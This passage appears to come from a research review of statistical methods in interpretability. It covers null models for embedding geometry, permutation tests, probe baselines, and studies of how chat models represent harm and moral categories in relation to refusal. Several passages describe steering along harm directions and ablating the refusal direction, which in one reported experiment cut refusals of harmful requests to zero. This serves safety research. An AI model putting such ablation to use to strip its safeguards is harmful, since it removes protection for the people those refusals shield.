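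Splitting the prompts does help with this problem. A researcher can find the line with one half of the prompts, project the other half onto it, and apply the dip test to the result. The second half needs no cluster labels, so this avoids the assignment step that invalidates the t-test. If the prompts are independent, a significant dip would be evidence of a real gap, though the gap could come from the kind of harm, the topic or the wording.

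## Null models for the geometry of embeddings and activations

The selective tests make assumptions about independence and variance that activations often violate. A more flexible alternative is to simulate artificial data, called a null model, that resemble the real activations in some respects but have no clusters. A researcher runs the same analysis on both and checks whether the real activations give a more extreme result. The conclusions depend on which properties the null model keeps, and a badly chosen one can make data without clusters look clustered or hide clusters that exist.

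### Three nulls for word embeddings

Quigley (2026) studied word embeddings, which are similar to activations but simpler, in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*. A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word and stays the same in every sentence. Quigley took 2,000 words each from GloVe and Word2Vec, two well-known sets of embeddings with 300 numbers per word, and scaled each vector to length 1. Quigley then compared the embeddings with three null models.

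| Null | How to generate it | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw points from a round bell-shaped cloud | Number of points and dimensions | Everything else |
| Covariance-matched | Draw points from a bell-shaped cloud with the data's mean, variances and correlations | Overall position, stretch and tilt of the cloud | Clusters and other finer structure |
| Marginal-permuted | Shuffle each dimension's values among the points | The set of values in each dimension | Correlations and all other links between dimensions |

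The isotropic null is easy to exceed, because any real embedding varies more in some directions than in others. The covariance-matched null is the main one. The marginal-permuted null can preserve clusters, so a test against it can miss them. In the earlier toy model, shuffling the activations among questions and commands would still leave two groups, at +10 and −10, with different members. So a statistic that exceeds the covariance-matched null but not the marginal-permuted one may reflect only the values of single dimensions.

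Quigley measures each difference as a standardized excess:

standardized excess = (value for the data − mean value over null draws) / (standard deviation over null draws)

The study used 10 draws per null and counted an excess of at least 3 standard deviations, in either direction, as evidence of structure. That threshold is probably too low, because two samples of words from the same GloVe embedding differed by about 3 standard deviations. Quigley estimates that a safe threshold is about 7.

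The clearest result concerns local dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a word's nearest neighbours spread out. If r₁ to r₂₀ are the distances to the 20 nearest neighbours, then

local dimension = 1 / (mean of log(r₂₀ / rⱼ) for j = 1 to 19)

In a space with few dimensions, a point's 20th nearest neighbour is much farther away than its first. With many dimensions, all 20 are at nearly the same distance, so the logarithms of the distance ratios are close to 0 and the estimated dimension is high. The average estimate over words was 26 for GloVe and 27 for Word2Vec, against 61 and 71 for their covariance-matched nulls, differences of more than 100 standard deviations. The null clouds fill all 300 dimensions, but the estimator gives only 61 to 71 for them because 2,000 points are far too few for an accurate estimate. Comparing 26 with 300 instead of with the null estimate would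 therefore greatly overestimate the structure in the embeddings.

Neighbouring words also had more neighbours in common than the null predicts. Quigley measured this with Ollivier-Ricci curvature, which was 0.167 for GloVe and 0.075 for its null. Earlier researchers had read a low ratio of Gromov's δ to the diameter as a sign that data are arranged like a tree. However, this ratio was 0.095 for GloVe and 0.107 for its null, a difference of 1.3 standard deviations, so a featureless cloud of the same shape looks about as tree-like. GloVe did differ from its null on this ratio when the vectors were not scaled to length 1.

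### Shuffled text and lists of hockey players

A difference from the covariance-matched null shows that there is structure, but not where it came from. To investigate the source, Quigley trained new embeddings on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia and on three copies with the tokens in random order. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but destroys its contexts. With skip-gram, one of the Word2Vec training methods, the local dimension was 34 below its null for the intact text and 4.6 below for the shuffled text. Most of the reduction in local dimension therefore depends on which words occur together.

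The curvature result was less clear. Skip-gram embeddings trained on shuffled text still had 91 percent of the excess, but for a different reason. The overlap arose because a few words had become near neighbours of very many others, with up to about 900 links compared with 74 in the original. Looking at more than one statistic is therefore useful, because quite different arrangements can give similar scores.

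Quigley also looked for dense clusters among 20,000 words, using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that leaves points in sparse regions unassigned. About 5 percent of the words fell into clusters, three in GloVe and seven in Word2Vec. The GloVe clusters were very common words and two kinds of decimal numbers. The Word2Vec clusters, from embeddings trained on news, included standard news-wire phrases, first names, cities from the start of news reports, and basketball and hockey players. Quigley attributes many of them to recurring formats, such as lists of players in match reports. None of the clusters in either model matched an expected category such as colours, animals or emotions. In the embeddings trained on Wikipedia, two of eight clusters did look like topics, one of them biochemistry.

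The shuffled texts produced no clusters at these settings, so the clusters did depend on context, but they did not group words by meaning. Removing them also left 73 percent of GloVe's excess curvature and 91 percent of Word2Vec's, so most of the curvature did not come from the clusters. Similarly, a group of harmful requests that passes every null may share a resemblance to exam questions or forum posts rather than the same kind of harm.

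### One dimension with most of the variance

The covariance-matched null worked well for word embeddings but can fail for chat models. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used it to judge whether directions for moral content and for refusal were unusually similar. A single dimension out of thousands holds 59 percent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but at most 1.4 percent in OLMo 3 7B.

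Random directions drawn from such a cloud nearly all point along the same dimension. If two of them each have 59 percent of their squared length along that dimension and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is about 0.59 or −0.59. Directions spread evenly over Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. In the actual null, the cosines were even higher, with the top 5 percent of random pairs above 0.995 in Qwen and above 0.90 in Llama. A cosine of 0.95 between two harm directions in Qwen would therefore not stand out from those of random pairs, even if the two directions had much in common.

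The participation ratio summarises how concentrated the variance is. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components,

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Ten components with equal variance give 10. If one of the ten has 90 percent of the variance and the others share the rest, the ratio is 1.2. Reblitz-Richardson measured 43 in OLMo, 1.5 in Llama and 1.0 in Qwen. (A 59 percent share isn't enough by itself for a ratio of 1.0, so other large dimensions presumably rise and fall together with that one.)

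The main remedy is to standardize by dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions count equally. This raised the ratio to 39 in Qwen and 89 in Llama. OLMo didn't have the problem, and the conclusion for it was the same before and after standardizing, which is some evidence that standardizing doesn't create results. But it can obscure real differences, since a dimension that barely varies counts as much as any other.

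A second remedy, removing every dimension that accounts for more than 5 percent of the variance, doesn't always agree with standardizing. In one test on Qwen, the refusal direction overlapped with the moral directions more than the control directions did after standardizing (0.20 against 0.10), but less after removal (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). In such cases, Reblitz-Richardson recommends measuring at another position or with another prompt format instead of trying to repair the null. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a related remedy, keeping these extreme values out of the networks that extract sparse features, made the most important features easier to explain in GPT-2 and Qwen but harder in Llama-3.1-8B.

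K-means on raw Qwen activations may sort requests mostly by their value on a single dimension. It would do the same on null data with the same dominant dimension, so the test might well find nothing even if the model separated fraud from violence in the other 3,583 dimensions.

### The token just before the answer

Standardizing did not help at the token just before the answer. At that position in OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson used moral directions as a positive control, because each should overlap strongly with the space spanned by other moral directions. The overlaps were 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, 0.557. Since the test failed to detect known moral content, it can't show that any other direction lacks moral content.

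No single dimension was responsible this time. The activations at this token simply vary in few directions.

| Model | Token just before the answer | Last token of the request | Average over the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 14.7 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 97.3 | 26.7 |

These are participation ratios from 240 texts per model. A fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, had a ratio of 9.4 before the answer, or 12.8 after standardizing. In a space of about 14.7 dimensions, a random direction has an overlap of about √(3 / 14.7) = 0.45 with any three-dimensional subspace, which makes a moral direction hard to distinguish from a random one. In 62.8 dimensions, the overlap would be 0.22.

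A study that clusters activations only at this token could therefore miss kinds of harm that are visible a few tokens earlier. Joad and colleagues took their refusal directions from a similar template token in Gemma 2, which Reblitz-Richardson didn't test. If Gemma 2's activations are as narrow there as those of the tested models, unrelated directions would typically have cosines of about 0.3 in absolute value, and some of the moderate similarities between kinds of refusal would be weak evidence that those kinds are related.

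The positive control is a better guide than the participation ratio to whether a position is useful. GPT-OSS had a low participation ratio, but its moral directions still scored above the null, 0.53 against 0.48.

### A null test for clusters of harmful requests

Suppose a researcher has 300 harmful requests, 50 in each of six categories, and their standardized activations at the last token of the request. The silhouette is one possible statistic, but it needs at least two clusters and so can never favour the answer "one". The gap statistic can. It starts from W(k), the sum of squared distances from all points to the centres of their clusters when there are k clusters:

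Gap(k) = (mean of log W(k) over null data sets) − log W(k)

W(k) always falls as k rises, and the gap is large when W(k) has fallen further than it does in data without clusters. *Uncovering the formation of ultra-compact dwarf galaxies by multivariate statistical analysis*, an astronomy paper from 2012, gives the usual rule for choosing k, which is to take the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k+1) − s(k+1), where s(k+1) is the simulation error. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, suggest leaving out the logarithm. Any k that satisfies the original rule also satisfies theirs, so their version never gives more clusters than the original.

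The dwarf-galaxy paper describes two common nulls. The first spreads points evenly over the range of each dimension, and the second spreads them evenly over a box aligned with the principal components. For points spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half divides W by 4. If the line is horizontal, both nulls are the same line, the gap is about 0 for every k, and the rule correctly gives one cluster. If the line runs diagonally across a square, the first null fills the whole square, and cutting a square in half divides W by only 1.6. The gap then rises by log(4 / 1.6) = 0.92 from one cluster to two, and the rule wrongly splits the line into clusters. The second null avoids this error. Activations are strongly correlated across dimensions, so the first null is a poor choice for them.

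A covariance-matched null avoids the error as well. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) improves SigClust, a test that uses such a null. Its statistic is the cluster index, W(2) / W(1), and lower values indicate stronger clustering. If we cut a large bell-shaped cloud in half across its longest direction, the index is about 1 − 0.64 × (that direction's share of the variance). A share of 59 percent gives 0.62, and a share of 5 percent gives 0.97. A null that understates the largest share will therefore make a featureless cloud look clustered. Huang and colleagues found that the original SigClust produced far too many false positives when one direction had a very large variance, and they corrected its variance estimates.

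300 prompts are too few to estimate the covariance well in 4,096 dimensions. The sample has no variance in most directions, and points simulated from it reproduce its errors and add new sampling error. As a rule of thumb, 1 / (participation ratio of a sample) is about 1 / (true ratio) + 1 / (number of points). If the true ratio is 40, a sample of 100 prompts has a ratio of about 29, and 100 points simulated from that sample have a ratio of about 22. The null's variance is then concentrated in fewer directions than the data's, so the null clusters too easily and the test can miss real groups.

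Shrinkage is a common repair. It mixes the sample covariance with a perfectly round cloud:

shrunk covariance = (1 − α) × sample covariance + α × average variance × identity matrix

But the shrunk null errs in the other direction, because it is rounder than the data. Quigley tested it on featureless clouds of 50 to 200 points in 300 dimensions, and the null alone produced excess curvature of 2.4 to 5.1 standard deviations. Some of these false results would have passed the threshold of 3.

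It may be better to reduce the number of dimensions first, as for Chen and Gao's test, although this could remove a distinction that contributes little to the overall variance. Quigley also suggests adjusting each simulated data set so that its covariance matches the data's exactly. Whichever method the researcher uses, the participation ratios of the null draws should be close to the data's. Quigley considers a null mismatched if the ratios differ by more than three standard deviations.

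Null data sets also need as many points as the real data. On one featureless cloud, Quigley's estimate of local dimension fell from 64 with 2,000 points to 32 with 50. A small self-harm category could therefore look more tightly organised than a large fraud category only because it has fewer points.

The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on every null data set, including any standardizing, dimension reduction and choice of k. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) does this for a set of 96 observations by clustering 1,000 simulated sets. If the researcher tried 28 layers and kept the best, each null needs the same 28 chances, or the researcher can choose the layer on separate prompts. For a statistic such as the silhouette, where higher is better, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the p-value:

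p = (1 + number of null data sets that score at least as high) / (1 + number of null data sets)

With 20 null data sets the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. A positive control is also useful. If the method can't find two clusters in a mixture of harmful requests and recipes, its failure to separate fraud from violence is uninformative.

### A silhouette of 0.119 and labels held fixed

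*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested clusters of benchmark tasks, rather than activations, against shuffled data. Saban grouped 1,253 tasks, mainly by which of 18 language models had failed each one, and found 25 clusters with a silhouette of 0.119. A second run, used for the test, found 23 clusters with a silhouette of 0.140. Saban then shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times and scored the shuffled data with the cluster labels from the real data instead of reclustering it. The mean silhouette was −0.085, and none of the 1,000 shuffles reached 0.140.

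This comparison was uneven because the algorithm had chosen the labels to fit the real data, while for the shuffled data they were arbitrary. The evenly spread line, which has a silhouette of 0.63 when cut in half, shows how little such a test can establish. If we shuffle the positions among the points and keep the labels, both groups are scattered over the whole line and the silhouette drops to about 0, so the original 0.63 counts as "highly significant". If we instead cluster the shuffled points again, we get the same line, the same cut and the same 0.63. The negative mean in Saban's test is also unsurprising, because the silhouette compares a task's own cluster with the nearest of the 22 others, and with arbitrary labels one of those 22 will usually be slightly nearer than its own.

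Saban's test shows that the labels match something in the real data that shuffling destroys. Saban did not test whether clustering the shuffled data afresh would also reach 0.140. The labels were kept fixed because 1,000 new clustering runs would have taken most of the computing budget, but 100 would have been enough for a p-value of 0.01.

The similarity that shuffling destroyed may also be an artifact of missing data rather than a shared pattern of failure. Twelve of the models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. About half of the tasks therefore had the same twelve values, which made them similar. Shuffling each model's column scatters those values and removes the similarity.

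### Baselines that keep the text

The simulated nulls contain no text, so clusters of prompts with similar vocabulary could appear significant against all of them. Researchers can test how much the trained model contributes by keeping the prompts and replacing the model with something simpler.

Word counts take less compute than any other replacement. Each prompt becomes a list with one number per word, usually reduced for words that are common across prompts (TF-IDF). Tsatsos compared probes with classifiers trained on single words, adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or only the length of the prompt. The classifier trained on character sequences performed best and served as the baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly reports how many percentage points a probe gains over the strongest baseline, which is more informative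 than the probe's accuracy alone.

Activations may add little to word counts for detecting harm in general. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking. Activations added much more for sentiment, where they scored 0.97 and TF-IDF scored 0.83, probably because word counts miss the meaning of phrases like "not bad". Word counts also do worse when the vocabulary changes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained both kinds of classifier on synthetic data, and the word-based one did significantly worse on other datasets. A fair comparison therefore needs prompts from a second collection.

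*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear readout on 10,583 harmful prompts to recognise ten harm categories from the activation at the last prompt token. The average AUROC was already 0.903 in the first layer and rose only moderately in later ones. One layer can do little more than gather information about which words are present, so much of this performance probably comes from vocabulary. Training a TF-IDF classifier on the same prompts would test this.

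The same comparison works for clusters. A researcher can run k-means on the word counts, on sentence embeddings and on the activations, then compute the adjusted Rand index between each clustering and the harm categories. Sentence embeddings, which Bennion and colleagues clustered, are a stricter baseline than word counts because they capture topic as well as wording.

The other useful replacement is a model with random weights, like the untrained copy of Olmo that Maruyama and Pace examined. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on the language model BERT with probes on 100 copies with random weights. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in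 the middle layers.

The *Dead Salmons* paper also tested a small model, Pythia-160m, keeping its trained word embeddings and randomising only the layers above them. Probes predicting the locations of places explained about 45 percent of the variation in location using the embeddings alone, and 38 percent using the output of the last random layer. Probes did slightly better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was far beyond what chance would explain.

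For harm categories, the milder version is the more demanding test because "phishing" and "scam" may already have similar trained embeddings, so a fraud cluster could appear before any layer has combined the words into a request.

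## Moral categories that a model encodes but may not use

A model can reliably represent a category without using it to determine whether to refuse. Some of the clearest evidence concerns moral categories rather than kinds of harm. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how three OLMo models represent the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgments to concerns about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The first three are "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and the other three are "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. If a model followed the theory, its direction for loyalty would be more similar to its direction for authority than to its direction for care.

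### Six moral directions

Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained one linear probe per foundation on 32 of the pairs and tested it on the other eight. In OLMo-2 1B, every probe reached 100 percent accuracy in at least one layer. But as with the harm probes of Shah and colleagues, no probe was trained or tested on distinguishing one category from another. Accuracy was already 94 to 100 percent in the first layer, which suggests that vocabulary alone is enough to separate most moral sentences from neutral ones.

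The probe directions for the six moral foundations had a mean cosine similarity of 0.26 at layer 7. Reblitz-Richardson trained six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. These also reached perfect accuracy, but their mean cosine similarity was only 0.013. When non-moral concepts shared the same 40 neutral sentences, much as the CatQA subcategories shared Alpaca's instructions, the mean rose to 0.53, about twice the figure for the moral foundations.

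The six foundations seem to share a component, but it may not be specifically moral. Moral sentences are often emotionally charged, and the study had no matched set of emotional but non-moral sentences. The non-moral concepts also have little to do with one another, so six related subjects, such as six sports, would have been a fairer comparison.

In 200 bootstrap resamples, the directions in layers 6 to 15 had average cosines of 0.79 to 0.85 with the directions from the full data. A harder check used 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and validated, five per foundation. In OLMo-2 7B, directions for the same foundation from the two collections had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations within the original collection averaged 0.41. Five vignettes give a noisy direction, and the shared neutral baseline in this comparison inflates the 0.41. Even so, the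 directions agreed far less across collections than across resamples, as Joad and colleagues also found.

### A test that could not reach significance

Hierarchical clustering of the six directions did not produce the predicted division at any layer. Care and sanctity were grouped together most often, sharing a cluster at 10 of 16 layers in OLMo-2 1B. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protection, of people or of sacred things, but that may read too much into the result. At all three layers with published cosines for every pair, care and sanctity were less similar than the average pair (0.23 against 0.26 at layer 7). They may have been grouped together because neither was close to the rest. Randomly splitting six items into two groups of three puts any given pair together 40 percent of the time, so 10 of 16 layers is not remarkable for the most frequent of 15 pairs.

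To test the predicted division directly, Reblitz-Richardson used a permutation test, which compares a predicted grouping with every other grouping of the same shape. The statistic was

difference = (mean cosine within groups) − (mean cosine between groups)

At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, the six pairs within groups average 0.265 and the nine pairs between groups average 0.260, a difference of 0.005. The test reassigns the group labels in every possible way and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the predicted one, that give a difference at least as large as the predicted one does.

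Six directions can be divided into three "individualizing" and three "binding" ones in 20 ways, but swapping the two labels leaves the statistic unchanged, so only 10 divisions are distinct. The predicted division ranked fourth at layer 7, which gives p = 4/10 = 0.40. The top-ranked division put care, fairness and loyalty in one group, with a difference of 0.030. Even if the predicted division had ranked first, p would have been 1/10 = 0.10, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 with any data.

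Running more shuffles would not lower the minimum p-value. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that the number of distinct outcomes sets this minimum, and ten thousand random shuffles would only repeat the same ten divisions. More sentences per foundation would make the six directions more accurate but would not increase their number.

The number of divisions grows quickly with the number of categories:

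| Categories | Group sizes | Distinct divisions | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 and 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 3 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 4 and 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 |

Two divisions that differ only by swapped labels count as one only if the groups are interchangeable. In the "lady tasting tea" experiment, a woman sorts eight cups into four with the milk poured first and four with the tea poured first. Swapping the labels turns a perfect answer into a completely wrong one, so all 70 labellings count. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests* (2019) finds that the standard test has no power at significance thresholds below 1/70, or about 0.014.

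Researchers who want to know whether harm categories form larger families should calculate the smallest p-value their test can produce before collecting data. Maruyama and Pace's seven categories, divided into three and four, are just enough to reach p < 0.05, but only if the predicted division ranks first among all 35 possible divisions, since ranking second gives 0.057. With ten categories divided into two groups of five, the predicted division could rank anywhere in the top six. If the researcher tests 16 layers and divides the threshold by 16 to correct for the multiple tests, even ten categories are too few.

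A failed test of this kind isn't evidence that the families don't exist, so Reblitz-Richardson reports no evidence for the predicted division, rather than evidence against it. The differences are more informative than the p-values. They lay between −0.014 and 0.007 across the 16 layers, so a strong division seems unlikely. A bootstrap interval around the difference would show how large a division the data can rule out, and a positive control with an artificial division would show whether the method can detect one.

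The same kind of test worked well with more items. Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions for 15 types of moral dilemma, each setting two foundations against each other. Directions for types that share a foundation, such as care against loyalty and care against authority, had a mean cosine of 0.273, compared with 0.196 for types that share none. Fifteen labels can be arranged in more than a billion ways, and the test gave p = 0.0001, the lowest value possible with 10,000 shuffles. This is decent evidence that the activations differ by foundation, though some of the similarity may come from shared words, for example among dilemmas about care.

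Clustering the activations for moral sentences without using the foundation labels produced clusters that barely matched the foundations. In OLMo-2 7B, the adjusted mutual information, which is mutual information corrected for chance, was at most 0.032. The foundations may therefore be readable from the activations without being the main way moral sentences differ there.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a closer match with human judgment. The foundations corresponded to separable directions, and projecting activations onto them reproduced the separation found in human-labelled text. This result concerns differences between individual foundations, so it doesn't conflict with the failure to find two larger families.

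### Why steering needs a random control

None of these measurements shows that a model uses the foundations. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing one foundation's direction from OLMo-2 7B affected continuations about that foundation more than those about the others. But the experiment had no comparison with random directions, so part of the effect could come from removing any direction. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) explains that amnesic probing makes this comparison by also removing the same number of randomly chosen directions, to account for the number of dimensions lost.

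Steering Llama-3.1-8B along its harm direction, much as Zhao and colleagues had done with other models, at first seemed to flip 23 percent of replies. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test on 100 items alongside 20 random directions of the same length, the harm direction flipped no replies, while the random directions flipped up to about 61 percent at the lower strength and 83 percent at the higher. The random directions had pushed the model towards indecision, where small changes can flip an answer. The number of flipped replies was therefore a poor measure of whether the model used the harm direction.

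### Interchange patching

A second study by the same researcher tested what refusal depends on in OLMo-3 7B, a chat model. Its main method, interchange patching, uses two matched requests. One might ask for help embezzling an employer's money and the other for help managing it honestly. The researcher runs the model on the first request and saves its activations, then runs it on the second and replaces some activations with the saved ones. If the model moves towards refusing the second request, the saved activations carried something that refusal depends on.

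One can also replace only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions and leave the rest alone. Reblitz-Richardson did this with a "moral subspace", made up of the directions that best capture the differences between moral sentences and matched neutral ones. The subspace had 1, 3, 8 or 16 dimensions. The researcher measured how far each swap moved the activation at the token just before the answer, both along the refusal direction and along a direction for approving or disapproving moral judgments. The result for each is a share:

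share transferred = (change after swapping only the moral subspace) / (change after swapping everything)

If swapping everything moves the refusal measure by 0.08 and swapping only the moral subspace moves it by 0.02, the share is 0.25.

| Dimensions of the moral subspace | Share for moral judgment | Share for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

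The refusal figures come from 42 pairs of requests. Widening the subspace from 3 to 16 dimensions raised the share for judgment by 0.20 but did not raise the share for refusal. Swapping a single harm direction transferred 0.33 of the refusal effect, about as much as swapping the whole moral subspace, while random directions transferred almost nothing. So OLMo-3's judgments of actions seem to use some moral information that its refusals don't.

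The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it appears in the table. The 95 percent interval for refusal at 16 dimensions runs from 0.13 to 0.41. This excludes the 0.66 for judgment but doesn't account for the uncertainty in that figure. In a direct comparison using a three-dimensional moral subspace, the shares differed by 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. According to an earlier power calculation, 42 pairs would be too few to settle this comparison, and about 140 would be needed.

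Reblitz-Richardson also describes how the conclusion changed as the data grew. With 11 pairs, the swap restricted to the moral subspace detectably affected refusal and a comparison swap didn't. This looked like a difference in kind, but two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the detection threshold. With 23 pairs, comparing the shares supported only a difference in degree. The test with subspaces of increasing size then suggested that refusal levels off. A further 19 pairs were inconclusive on their own, though the difference was in the same direction.

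The similar shares for the harm direction and the moral subspace also don't prove that both carry the same information. When the researcher removed the harm direction from the moral subspace, swapping what was left still had about half the original effect on refusal, although that remaining effect was too small to measure reliably. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the 16 moral dimensions. That part could include differences between fraud and hate speech, since the moral subspace came from sentences about moral conduct rather than from kinds of harmful request.

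### Different results in Llama and Qwen

Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B depended on a much broader range of moral information. Reblitz-Richardson found that swapping the moral subspace transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while swapping a single harm direction transferred 0.59 of the effect on refusal. These figures come from layer 12. At layer 16, which was first chosen for the comparison, removing harmful content no longer had a consistent effect on Llama's refusal measure. The model had apparently computed its refusal by then, so a swap at that layer came too late to show what the refusal depended on.

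The gap between judgment and refusal in OLMo-3 also depends on the layer measured. At layer 12, the shares were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, much closer than in the main experiment, but the contrast with Llama remains.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the share for refusal was 0.54, compared with 0.38 for a single harm direction, so its refusals appear to depend on more than that direction. The difference between judgment and refusal was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, so 19 pairs were too few to show whether Qwen's refusals use moral information as broadly as its judgments do.

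Three models are too few to tell why the results differ, since the models have different training data, tokenizers and developers, and any of these could matter. The main OLMo-3 result also concerns positions along internal directions rather than refusals. OLMo-3 refused only about 17 percent of the most severe requests in a set graded by harmful intent, so there were few refusals to measure.

However, an experiment on the models' answers fits the same pattern. Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3's weights lowered its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 57.5 percent to zero, while its accuracy on 48 moral-judgment questions went from 75 to 79 percent. The same edit to Llama lowered its refusal rate only from 90 to 47.5 percent, and its accuracy on the moral questions fell from 75 to 60 percent. In Llama, refusal and moral judgment seem to depend partly on the same information.

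A harm category could similarly be readable and recur on new prompts without influencing whether a model refuses, yet affect something else the model does. A model might refuse fraud and self-harm requests equally often, but the distinction could still affect whether it mentions a crisis line. Researchers would miss this effect if they swapped the category residuals between such requests and measured only the refusal rate. They would also need to measure the reasons and advice in the model's answers, and to check that swapping random directions of the same size changes those answers less.

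## Harmful requests paired with harmless ones on the same topic

To test whether a kind of harm affects a model's answers, researchers first need a direction that represents that kind of harm and as little else as possible. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by comparing two token positions. Park and colleagues tried to separate each kind of harm from harm in general by pairing every harmful request with a harmless one on nearly the same topic.

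### Harmfulness, refusal and reversed answers

Zhao and colleagues began by noting that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. The decision to refuse therefore seems to form at those tokens, after the model has read the request. Activations for harmless requests that a model had wrongly refused were consistent with this. They were closer to those for other harmless requests at the last token of the request, but closer to those for refused requests at the last template token.

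Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse it, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues designed the reply-inversion task, which asks the model whether a request could cause harm, as in the earlier cake example. A direction that makes the request seem harmful should push the model towards "Certainly", while one that only triggers words of refusal should push it towards "No".

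For a request to make a bomb, Zhao and colleagues could change the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No" by either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction. A "No" can therefore mean that the model no longer treats the request as harmful or that it is just producing a word of refusal, so the switch to "Certainly" is the more informative result.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied between risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent. This would fit a model that represented several kinds of harm and refused them all in the same way. But the categories also differ in topic, and a request's last token carries information about topic. That alone could make the harmfulness directions vary, even if the model represented harm in only one way.

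### Removing the shared harm component

Park and colleagues tried to cancel out the topic. For each of the 11 CatQA categories they built 100 pairs of requests, 20 per subcategory, that matched closely in topic and sentence form but differed in harmful intent. They also built a mixed set of 100 pairs from all categories. From these sets they computed a harm direction v for each category and a general harm direction g, all at the last token of the request. The category residual is what remains of v after removing the part that lies along g:

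category residual = v − (v · g / |g|²) × g

If g is (3, 0) and v is (2, 1), then v · g is 6 and |g|² is 9. The part of v along g is 6/9 × (3, 0) = (2, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 1), perpendicular to g.

The pairs avoid the shared harmless baseline that made the directions of Shah and colleagues look alike. They also remove some superficial differences between the harmful and harmless collections. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that AdvBench prompts end with a full stop and Alpaca instructions usually don't, so punctuation alone separates the two almost perfectly. This matters especially at the last token of the request, which may be the full stop. In all 11 pairs that Park and colleagues print, both requests end with the same punctuation.

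However, Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. Every harmful request in their data was therefore refused, and only the choice of token position separates harmfulness from refusal. Adding harmful requests that the model answered would break this correlation.

### Which residuals made harmless requests seem harmful

Park and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with each residual while the models read 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. In one experiment, they used the reply-inversion task and counted how many more answers became "Certainly". In another, they let the models respond to the instructions normally and counted refusals.

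The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects on harm judgments in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five (malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice) had little or no effect.

The models largely agreed on the order of the categories. A rank correlation is 1 if two models order them identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated:

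| Models compared | Order by harm judgments | Order by refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The size of the effects is harder to compare because Qwen's answers changed little until the steering strength reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for the other two models.

The difference between harm judgments and refusals was clearest in Qwen. The hate residual raised harm judgments by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0 percent of the instructions. The residual for illegal activity raised harm judgments by 5.1 points and led to 7.1 percent refusals. With 99 instructions, that is one refusal for hate and seven for illegal activity, and a difference that small could be chance. The gap between 60 changed judgments and one refusal is much harder to explain by chance. But the two experiments weren't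 quite equivalent. Park and colleagues steered only the instruction's tokens when measuring harm judgments, and they steered the template tokens as well when measuring refusals. They also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss refusals worded differently.

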